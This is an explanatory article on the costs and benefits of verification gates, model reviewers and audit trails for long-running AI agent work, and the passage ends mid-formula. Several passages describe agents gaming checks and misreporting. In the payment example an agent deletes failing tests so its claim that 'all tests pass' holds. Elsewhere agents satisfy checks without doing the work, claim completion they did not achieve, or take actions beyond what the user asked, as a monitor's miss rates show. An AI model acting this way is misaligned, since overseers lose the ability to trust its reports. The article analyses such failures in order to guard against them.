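# When verification gates and audit trails are worth their cost in long-running AI agent work

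## The decision and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. Companies now give agents jobs that last hours or days. When an agent reports that its job is done, a person or a program has to decide whether to believe the report. Verification gates and audit trails are two controls on that decision, and both take money, time and human attention.

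Suppose an online shop takes payments through a software library whose supplier is about to stop supporting the old version. An engineer asks an agent to move the shop to the new one. Over two days, the agent reads the supplier's migration notes, rewrites sixty files, runs the shop's tests and fixes what fails. On the second evening, it reports that the upgrade is finished and all tests pass. The engineer has seen perhaps a twentieth of what it did. If she accepts the report, the new code will be charging customers' cards by morning.

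She could accept the agent's report without checking it, or she could read all sixty files, which might take her most of a day. She could also hold the release until she had results from a trial charge and refund and from a fresh test run on a machine the agent could not alter. The decision may not be hers, since the finance department is responsible for refunds. If the agent had deleted two refund tests that kept failing on the first day, its statement that all tests pass would be true but weak evidence that refunds work.

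### The terms

The upgrade is a long-running workflow, meaning agent work that lasts hours or days, or spans several sessions, so that later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent misreads the supplier's rounding rule on Monday morning, it may have written thirty files based on the mistake by Tuesday evening.

A completion claim is the agent's statement that a task, or a stage of it, is done. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) distinguishes this claim from execution, acceptance and completion. Execution is the work itself, acceptance is the judgment that the claim meets the system's conditions, and completion is the result that outsiders then see. People say "it's done" to mean any of these. When a team treats the agent's claim as completion, no one is responsible for judging whether the claim meets the conditions.

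A verification gate is a point where work cannot advance or count as done until a check has passed. The admission rule is the set of written conditions that a claim must meet at the gate. For the payment upgrade, the rule might require a passing test run on a clean machine, a named person's approval for every deleted test, and a trial refund that matches its charge to the cent.

A gate is fail-closed if it withholds acceptance whenever evidence is missing or unclear. If the supplier's test system is down and the trial refund cannot run, a fail-closed gate keeps the upgrade out, while a gate that stops only visible failures lets it through because no test has failed. Either kind of gate can accept defective work (a false pass) or reject sound work (a false block).

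An audit trail is a durable, ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct what the agent and its supervisors did, on what evidence and by whose authority. Two days of raw agent output on the engineer's laptop may not qualify, even if it contains every fact, because a colleague could search it for an afternoon without finding out who agreed to drop the refund tests.

### Two separate purchases

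A verification gate can stop a faulty upgrade before it harms customers, but it adds work to every job, including the sound ones. An audit trail doesn't stop a bad change, but it helps afterwards, when someone needs to find the cause of a fault, undo it or answer for it. If a bank disputes a double charge six weeks later, a bare "pass" from the gate won't show an investigator what the shop had checked.

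The payment upgrade needs both a verification gate and an audit trail, because a fault would immediately cost customers money and other people would later demand an explanation.

Other work needs only a gate. Suppose an agent converts 200,000 scanned photographs to a new lossless file format, and the company plans to delete the originals afterwards. Before the deletion, a program can compare every converted image with its original, pixel by pixel. That check is very valuable, but a detailed history of how the agent organised the conversion would add almost nothing, because it could not restore a lost picture and nobody is likely to ask how an intact one was converted.

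An audit trail without a verification gate suits work that people can easily reverse but may later have to explain. For example, an agent might spend a week sorting customers' suggestions and proposing which ones to drop. No check could establish at the time whether it chose well, and a product manager can restore any suggestion with a click. But months later someone may ask why the company ignored a particular request, and the product manager can answer from the agent's recorded reasons.

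Some work needs neither verification gates nor an audit trail. For example, if an agent spends an afternoon making mock-up screens for one meeting, the people there will look at the screens and then throw them away.

### What the controls consume, and who pays

Overhead is everything the controls use up. It helps to separate its parts, because different people bear them.

| Kind of overhead | In the payment upgrade | Who bears it |
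|---|---|---|
| Computation | A fresh test run; perhaps a second AI model that reads the changes | The budget that pays for machines and model use |
| Waiting | Finished code sits idle until the check ends | Whoever needs the upgrade, and any later work that builds on it |
| Human attention | The engineer reads the evidence and settles doubtful points | The engineer, and the people whose work she puts off |
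| Storage | Test logs and approvals, perhaps for years | The team that runs the archive and protects any private data in it |
| Upkeep | Tests and rules need changes whenever the shop changes | The engineers who maintain them |
| False blocks | An unreliable test holds back a sound upgrade | The person who asked for the work, and whoever investigates |

Nguyen and Tran add that someone or something has to do the clerical work of assembling the evidence for each claim and keeping its ownership explicit. They could not measure how much time or model use any of this took, because their system did not consistently record either.

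Human attention is often the first resource to run out. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a software product entirely with Codex, the company's coding agent. Over five months, the team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. As output grew, the human capacity to check it became the bottleneck. If, hypothetically, each change needed a half-hour review by a person, each engineer would spend an average of an hour and three-quarters a day on reviews. The team moved almost all of the review work to agents that check one another's work.

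That moves the cost to computation, where it can still be large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. If model reviewers added a tenth to those bills (again an invented rate), the median researcher's bill would rise by $240 a day.

The person who orders a control may see little of its cost. A compliance officer can easily ask for a fuller audit trail, but engineers will have to maintain it for years. An estimate that counts only the model bill leaves out that work, so it will tend to understate what the control costs.

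### How long agents can work

These questions matter more as agents take on longer work, because the person who receives the claim has seen a smaller share of the work behind it. Lopopolo reports single Codex runs of more than six hours on one task, often while the engineers slept. But running time is a poor measure of how much work an agent can do, because a slow agent takes longer than a fast one for the same work.

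The best-known measure uses human time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, draws on more than a hundred software tasks. For most of these, METR paid skilled people to do the task and timed those who succeeded. It then gives agents the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a four-hour horizon need not run for four hours.

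According to the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at about four hours. The same tasks can't reliably measure the 50% horizon of such a model. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next round of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and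 its staff found none of them useful. This complicates the decision to add a gate, because agents are strongest where a program can easily check the result and weakest where the check also needs a person.

The four-hour figure is also less certain than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times carried a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals. That would put the four-hour figure anywhere from under two hours to a little over nine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty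 for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Success rates are lower for work inside companies. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time in such settings are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

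Much of the gap between four hours and 16 minutes probably comes from differences in the tasks. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear success criteria that software can score. The people it timed also started each task without background, as a new hire would, so an engineer who knew the code might need far less than four hours for a "four-hour" task. The payment upgrade looks more like messy company work than like a benchmark, and the lower figures are safer for planning that kind of work.

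METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. A careful reviewer may therefore reject work that passes its tests. The success rates don't show how often agents falsely claim to have finished, since an agent that fails may say so. But at a 35% success rate, nobody can safely accept an agent's claim that a day-long job is done without checking it.

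### The claim to test

In May 2026, Nguyen and Tran of Vietnam Maritime University argued that a gate with a traceable record fits best where a wrong decision about whether the work is complete would have serious consequences. Their examples are software changes, evidence-based research synthesis (combining the findings of many sources into one answer), regulated review and other long-lived tasks. The design suits disposable or low-risk tasks less well, because the overhead can outweigh the benefit. They add the condition that tasks must be sorted into tiers, classes that get the same strength of control because their risks are similar, and that the controls on the lightest tier must stay light.

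This is the paper's judgment, not a measured result. The paper states that it did not compare gated with ungated work, and almost all the verification events it counted came from synthetic or other non-production activity.

The claim also links a task's length to the harm its errors cause, though the two can vary independently. An agent may spend three days on a prototype that nobody will keep, or thirty seconds changing the account number on a supplier's invoice. Length makes errors more likely to build on one another and harder to spot, but it does not make them serious.

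Knowing that a job is in software, the first example on the list, is not enough to decide whether a gate is worth having. Lopopolo's team keeps blocking gates on merges to a minimum because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Automated rules still enforce the structure of the code, and the team stores decision logs for complex work alongside it. Lopopolo adds that having so few gates would be irresponsible where output is low. The team's product was an internal beta with a few hundred users, where a bad change could presumably wait an hour for a fix. But if the online shop charges four thousand customers twice overnight, correcting the file in the morning will not return their money.

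## Calculating whether a gate pays

A verification gate is worth running when it prevents more loss than it costs to run. Seven quantities are enough to compare the two, and a team can usually estimate each one roughly for a given kind of task.

### The break-even condition

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that work the agent claims to have finished is defective | 0.10 |
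| d | Share of defective work that the gate catches | 0.7 |
| f | Share of sound work that the gate blocks | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of one check | $15 |
| R | Cost of repairing a defect at the gate | $100 |
| B | Cost of a false block | $40 |
| L | Loss from a defect that passes, including the later repair | The unknown |

Without a gate, each claim costs p × L on average. With a gate, the team pays c for every claim. If the work is defective, the gate catches it with probability d and someone repairs it for R. Otherwise the defect passes and the loss is L. If the work is sound, there is still a chance f that the gate blocks it, which costs B. The average cost per claim becomes c + p × d × R + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × B. That is lower than p × L when:

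p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the saving from catching defects early, and the right side is the cost of the checks and the false blocks.

Suppose the values in the table describe an agent that changes the online shop's discount rules. The right side is $15 + 0.9 × 0.1 × $40 = $18.60. The left side is 0.07 × (L − $100), so the gate pays once L exceeds about $366. If a wrong discount typically costs the shop $200 before someone notices, the gate loses money. If it costs $1,000, the gate saves an average of $44.40 per claim. The threshold depends heavily on p. For an agent whose work is defective only 2% of the time, L would have to exceed about $1,450.

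*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler rule for data that software reads from financial documents. A person should review a field when its chance of being correct is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the chance that the field is still wrong after the review. This is the same condition with the costs of repairs and false blocks set to zero.

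Leaving false blocks, where the gate rejects correct work, out of the calculation can distort it more than any error in the price of the check. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a model reviewer on simulated retail customer service. It cost less than one cent per episode and rejected 61% of the invalid episodes, but also 17% of the correct ones. Their break-even formula still counts those rejected correct episodes as successes. On their counts, if the fee is the only cost, the reviewer is worth using once a false pass costs about two cents more than a repair. If each false block also took a hypothetical $5 of a clerk's time to sort out, that threshold would rise to nearly $1.

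Human review can also cost more than the errors it prevents. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares full automation with a policy that sends some cases to a reviewer. When a missed case cost 5 units, the review policy cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268), but when a miss cost 100 units, it cost 78% less. Those figures assume a perfect reviewer. In a simulation where the reviewer was right 90% of the time, the final decisions were 91.3% accurate, compared with 92.7% without review. The break-even condition leaves out the errors a reviewer introduces into sound work, so it overstates the value of a gate with a careless reviewer.

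### Deming's all-or-none rule

A perfect check has d = 1 and f = 0, which reduces the condition to p > c / (L − R). The statistician W. Edwards Deming published essentially this rule in 1986 for factories that buy parts from suppliers. Baudin (2017) gives the tipping point as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above the tipping point, and none if it is below.

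SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions. The factory deals with a single part, tests every finished product, and has spares to replace defective parts. A defective part always makes the product fail, and a good part never does.

Under these assumptions, inspecting only some of the parts can't be the cheapest policy. Every part has the same expected saving, so if it pays to inspect one, it pays to inspect them all. (A sample is still useful for estimating p.)

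If a wrong discount costs the shop $400, a perfect $15 check pays for itself when more than 5% of the agent's changes are defective. The imperfect gate in the table breaks even at about 9%.

The rule only works for a group of tasks with similar error rates. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are product descriptions, with a 2% error rate, and half are discount changes, with a 20% rate. The average is 11%, which is above the 9% error rate at which a gate breaks even, so a team using only the average would gate both. If the costs are the same for both, gating the product descriptions would lose money.

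A reviewer can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing a defect falls exponentially with time. In its example, finding an existing defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from under a minute at 1% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

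In Lijo's model, a better agent doesn't lead to fewer escaped defects until its error rate drops below 0.85%, because until then the reviewer responds by spending less time checking. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in AI-written company briefs and knew how often the drafts were wrong. It checked everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point instead of adjusting its effort gradually, which is closer to Deming's rule than to Lijo's model.

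### Why length matters

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, which roughly matches the p of 0.10 in the table. It completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100), which raises p to 0.63. With the other figures unchanged, the gate on discount rules would then pay once L exceeded about $137 instead of $366. In practice, a longer job also costs more to check and repair.

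This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error spoils the job. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for METR's time-horizon data, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. Later analyses, including Ord's own in 2026, fitted curves suggesting that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If so, a team should put its gates early in a run.

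*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the time-horizon curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk of failure is constant within each group. When tasks are long, nearly all the hard ones already fail, so lengthening them further adds few new failures. The overall risk appears to fall even though no task has become safer.

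To get around this problem, Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, which show how often two attempts both succeed. He found no evidence that the risk falls over the course of a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested that it rises. In the newer data, that finding disappeared when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The evidence for a rising risk also rests on assumptions that nobody can verify from the data, and another explanation is that long tasks may be harder for agents than their human times suggest.

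*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that errors are not independent. It estimates that the agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The paper warns that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

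Agents also recover from many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents using computers and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors this way. If the same share applied to the 100-step job, about 0.48% of steps would leave a lasting error, and the job would succeed 62% of the time.

How much one error matters depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), based on 10,664 agent runs, reports that success fell roughly geometrically with length, as the simple model predicts. Even for the largest models, the fall was steepest in a task where one wrong edit made every later step wrong.

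The 37% figure is therefore only a starting point. When errors cluster, more runs are clean than the average error rate implies, and agents that correct their own errors raise that number further. If the risk of error rises during a task, estimates from short jobs would be too optimistic. A team can estimate p better from the share of finished jobs of similar length that turned out to be defective.

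### How far apart to place gates

An agent can build on an error for a long time before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Intermediate gates limit how much work the agent builds on an error, but each gate takes time.

Suppose a check takes time C, the agent makes an error every M hours of work on average, and the gates are T hours apart. Nobody sees an error until the next gate, and the agent then redoes everything since the last one. For each hour of work, the checks take C / T hours and the repeated work takes about T / M hours. The first term falls as the gates move apart and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

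T = √(C × M)

With a 6-minute check (0.1 hours) and one error every 10 hours, the best interval is √(0.1 × 10) = 1 hour. Checks and repeated work then each add about 10% to the running time. Gates every half hour or every two hours would raise the total only from 20% to 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. Gates every four hours would raise it to more than 40%.

Engineers who run large computers have long faced a similar problem in deciding how often to save a program's state so that a crash doesn't destroy all its work. The standard formula for the time between these checkpoints, Young's formula, is √(2 × C × M), which gives about 85 minutes with the same figures. The 2 is there because a crash is visible immediately and happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys only half an interval of work. An agent that doesn't notice its error carries on to the next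 gate, and the whole interval is lost. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's formula still works for errors that surface late, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the interval, but it does when the gate itself reveals the error.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact version for agents, which gives 57 minutes in this example. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 4.9% per step. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains succeeded. They fixed their rule in advance, and it called for a check every four steps. With that policy, the cheapest that met their reliability target, one chain in 100 failed.

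The test used a program that checked each segment perfectly, and the formula also assumes that the error rate is steady and that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. Real work will rarely meet all these conditions. If a reviewer needs twice as long to read twice as much, spacing checks further apart saves no checking time, and the team should check as often as it can.

The formula also assumes that the agent can restart from the last accepted state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that with current tools, a restored agent can repeat earlier actions, including payments. For the payment upgrade, the engineer should therefore put a gate before the first real charge, wherever that falls in the schedule.

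Spacing checks evenly may not be the best way to use them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 75.0% of problems when possible next actions were compared every five steps, which put checks on 21% of steps. The agent solved 76.6% when checks ran only in the closing phase, on 4% of steps. The difference in success is small, but the second policy used about a fifth as many checks.

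### The queue for human review

A half-hour review can hold up work for much longer than half an hour, because the reviewer may be busy. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to human review of AI work:

mean wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + v) / 2 × mean review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and v measures how much the reviews vary in length. In the simplest model, claims arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in turn, and v is 1. If reviews average 30 minutes, the mean wait is 2 hours at 80% load (about 13 claims per eight-hour day) and 9.5 hours at 95% load (about 15 claims).

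If every review took exactly 30 minutes, v would be 0 and the waits would halve. A few very long reviews raise v and lengthen the waits, so sending large changes to a separate reviewer can help.

Work that fails review usually comes back for a second review. In the discount example, the gate blocks 16% of claims, 7% because they are defective and 9% by mistake. If each blocked claim comes back once and the 80% load didn't already include these second reviews, the load rises to about 93% and the mean wait to over 6 hours.

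The cost of waiting should be included in c. If each hour of delay costs the shop an invented $5, the break-even loss rises from $366 to about $509 at 80% load and about $1,044 at 95%. Queues also affect how far apart gates should be. An agent that stops for a 2-hour wait and a 30-minute review loses 2.5 hours at each gate. If it makes one error every 10 hours, the gates should be five hours apart by the square-root rule, or about four by the exact formula. Hourly gates are realistic only if the check is automatic or the reviewer is nearly idle.

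A long queue can also make the check worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer rationally skips drafts that would otherwise be worth checking. In one example, when risky drafts become more common, the perceived risk at which the reviewer starts to check rises from about 11% to 33%. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to assume that d stays at 0.7 when the workload doubles.

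### Criteria for fit

A team that can't put numbers on these quantities can still ask which way each one points.

| Criterion | What it changes | A gate fits better when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong acceptance | L | A defect costs far more than a check |
| Reversibility | L | Nobody can fully undo the result |
| Delay before errors surface | L | Harm builds up before anyone notices |
| Error rate | p | The agent often fails at this kind of task, or the run is long |
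| Checkability | c, d and f | A cheap check catches the costly defects and rarely blocks sound work |
| Volume | Set-up cost per task, and waiting | Many similar tasks share the set-up cost, and reviewers can keep up |

The payment upgrade does well on the first three criteria. A wrong charge loses the shop money and goodwill, a refund doesn't fully repair the damage, and a rounding error might go unnoticed until customers check their statements. The upgrade is also fairly easy to check, because a trial refund either matches its charge or doesn't.

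Whether a caught defect can still be reversed depends on where the gate is. Zhang and colleagues tested a model reviewer that read the conversation after the agent had finished, so a rejection could leave a wrong refund or cancellation in place. Counting such defects in d would overstate the gate's benefit, because it catches them too late.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking costs more when feedback is slow and when few people have the necessary expertise. If nobody will know for two years whether an agent's maintenance plan for a bridge was sound, the reviewer has to be an engineer who can judge the plan without seeing the result. A gate would be most valuable in such cases, but it is also expensive and may not catch much.

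Higher volume spreads a gate's set-up cost over more claims, but it can also create a queue if a person must check each one. A gate that costs $5,000 to build and saves $44.40 per claim recovers its set-up cost after 113 claims. A team that expects twenty such claims a year should probably have a person look at each one instead. But if a thousand claims arrive each week and each needs a person, the queue may cost more than the defects.

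### Where expected value misleads

The break-even condition compares averages, so it works well when losses are small and frequent but can be unreliable when a single loss is large enough to ruin the company.

Suppose each job has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a defect that would cost $1 million. The same gate as before has an expected saving of about $7 per job and costs about $19, so skipping it costs less on average. Over 10,000 jobs a year, the average saving from skipping it is $120,000. But the chance of losing $1 million in a given year is then 9.5%, compared with about 3% with the gate. An insurer might accept that risk, but a shop with $400,000 in the bank should not, because one such loss would put it out of business. The shop should decide what chance of ruin it can tolerate and then choose controls that keep it below that level.

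The condition also leaves out the option of not using the agent. A larger L always favours the gate over no gate, but when the stakes are very high, doing the job by hand can be better than either. About 3.6% of the work that passes the gate in the table is still defective. If doing the job by hand would cost an extra $2,000 and remove that risk, it is the better choice once a defect would cost more than $56,000, even for work that has passed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can check a remembered fact before acting on it. An imperfect check is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes. When the stakes are lower, the agent may as well act without checking, and when they are higher, it should decline to act. For the shop, a cap on the size of any automatic refund might do more good than a better check, because it lowers L directly.

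A single figure for d also doesn't show which defects the gate misses. Suppose seven of ten defects are spelling mistakes that cost $50 each and three are wrong refunds that cost $2,000 each. A gate that catches only the spelling mistakes has a d of 0.7, but it prevents only $350 of the $6,350 in losses. At $100 per repair, it would be cheaper to leave the spelling mistakes in. The estimate of d should therefore give more weight to costlier defects.

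Often the biggest problem is that nobody knows p. If a team audits k pieces of work and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/k. For the discount agent with L at $1,000, the gate costs more than it saves when p falls below about 3%, so the team would need about 100 clean audits in a row before it could safely remove the gate. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, it would need 352. The audits also have to be better than the gate at finding defects, or a clean record may only mean that both missed the same things.

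Until then, it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value can lose about 34 minutes per task, mostly because more defects escape. One who believes it is ten times too high loses only about 7 minutes. His experiment with the AI reviewer supports this. When he told it that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

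## Choosing the check: tests, model reviewers and human approval

A verification gate can check work with fixed code, a second AI model or a person. That choice largely determines how many defects the gate catches and how often it blocks sound work. Each kind of checker tends to miss different defects.

| | Deterministic check | Model reviewer | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | Very low, once someone has written it | A model bill, larger if the reviewer explores the whole code base | Minutes or hours of a skilled person's time |
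| Defects it catches | Those its author foresaw | Some of almost every kind | Potentially any kind, but few if the person is rushed or tired |
| False blocks | Correct work that differs from what the author expected | Misread intentions and imagined bugs | Few if the person approves nearly everything |
| Independence from the agent | High, if the agent can't change the check | Often low, especially if both use the same model | High, unless the person relies on the agent's own account |
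| How a failure shows | The same wrong verdict on every run | A plausible but wrong comment, or silence | An approval that looks the same as a careful one |

### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check runs fixed code on the agent's work and compares the result with a condition written beforehand. One example is the trial refund in the payment upgrade, which has to match its charge. The check takes seconds, and the agent's opinion of its own work doesn't affect the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 agent runs across four models. One model submitted work in every one of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

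A check doesn't cover anything its author left out. For example, the yen has no smaller unit, so code that multiplies every price by 100 to convert it to cents would charge Japanese customers 100 times the listed price. A refund test in dollars would pass, and so would one in yen, because the wrong refund would match the wrong charge. To catch the error, someone has to think of comparing the charge with the listed price.

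A specification can also be too strict, even after experts have reviewed it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to compare coding agents. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project, and its tests come from the fix the project adopted. The agent sees the report but not the tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three experts independently reviewed each one to remove unfair problems.

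OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. The company concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other faults.

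OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so problems with unfair tests were more likely to be included. The 59.4% therefore applies only to those 138. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The audit is good evidence of false blocks but weak evidence about false passes, because a model would appear to solve problems easily when their tests accept wrong solutions, and the audit would tend to leave those problems out.

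Repeating a deterministic check gives the same result, even when that result is wrong. A test is more likely to be faulty if several different, apparently sound attempts all fail at the same point. If the result changes between runs, the environment may be the cause. OpenAI found that some of the original benchmark's tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. False passes are harder to notice because they cause no visible problem until a customer complains.

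Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work properly, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the check that judges it.

### Model reviewers

A model reviewer reads the agent's work and returns a verdict or a list of problems. It can check things that are hard to write as fixed conditions, such as whether an error message would make sense to a customer or whether the new code follows the supplier's migration notes. But it can miss a defect because it lacks the relevant file, has no information about what the team intended, or makes the same mistake as the agent.

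*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. To measure this, people judged which of the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects were wrong and which identified important problems.

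The team had to balance precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct, against recall, the share of real defects it finds. It gave priority to precision because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug costs $100 if nobody finds it, checking a comment costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 25% sure. For a payment bug that would cost $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. Favoring precision therefore makes more sense for everyday comments to developers than for a gate that protects customers' money. Developers can give the Codex reviewer written instructions to report only the most certain and critical faults, as many faults as possible, or something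 in between.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors altered their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a trivial one. The figures also don't measure recall.

On a set of known bugs, the reviewer had higher recall on human code than on Codex's code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when the team cut the computation available for each review. But an earlier version of the reviewer had found these bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't count defects that both versions missed.

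Reducing false blocks usually means missing more defects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a model that checks a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A second stage, which reconsiders only what the first one flags, reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised missed actions to 17%. With only 52 real cases in the test, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

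When real problems are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even at a 0.4% false-block rate. If one action in 1,000 oversteps (a hypothetical rate), this check would stop about six actions in every 1,200, and only one of those would be a real overstep. Anthropic lets the agent try another approach after a block, so a false block usually leads to a single retry.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

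The cheapest model reviewer is the agent itself, asked to check its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches, either in the conversation where the model had written the patch or in a new conversation that presented the patch as outside material. In the new conversation, the models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. In the original conversation, that fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because the models rated their own failing patches too highly. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to reason.

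In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Presenting errors as someone else's seems to help much less when models make the errors naturally. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

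The benefit also shrinks when the reviewer has to find defects instead of rating a patch. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh-session review found 27.1% of them, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms than the single review, but its overall score was not significantly better. It clearly beat a second review in the original session, which found 22.7%. This is a small, single-author preprint, and Song withdrew some of its original claims after finding one set of records unreliable.

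A fresh session is still worth using because it takes so little effort. But every kind of review in Song's test missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a fresh session won't make a weak reviewer dependable enough to use as a gate.

### Errors that reviewers share

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, together they still miss 30%, and the second review adds cost without catching anything more.

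For cases in between, let m be the share that each reviewer misses and r the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

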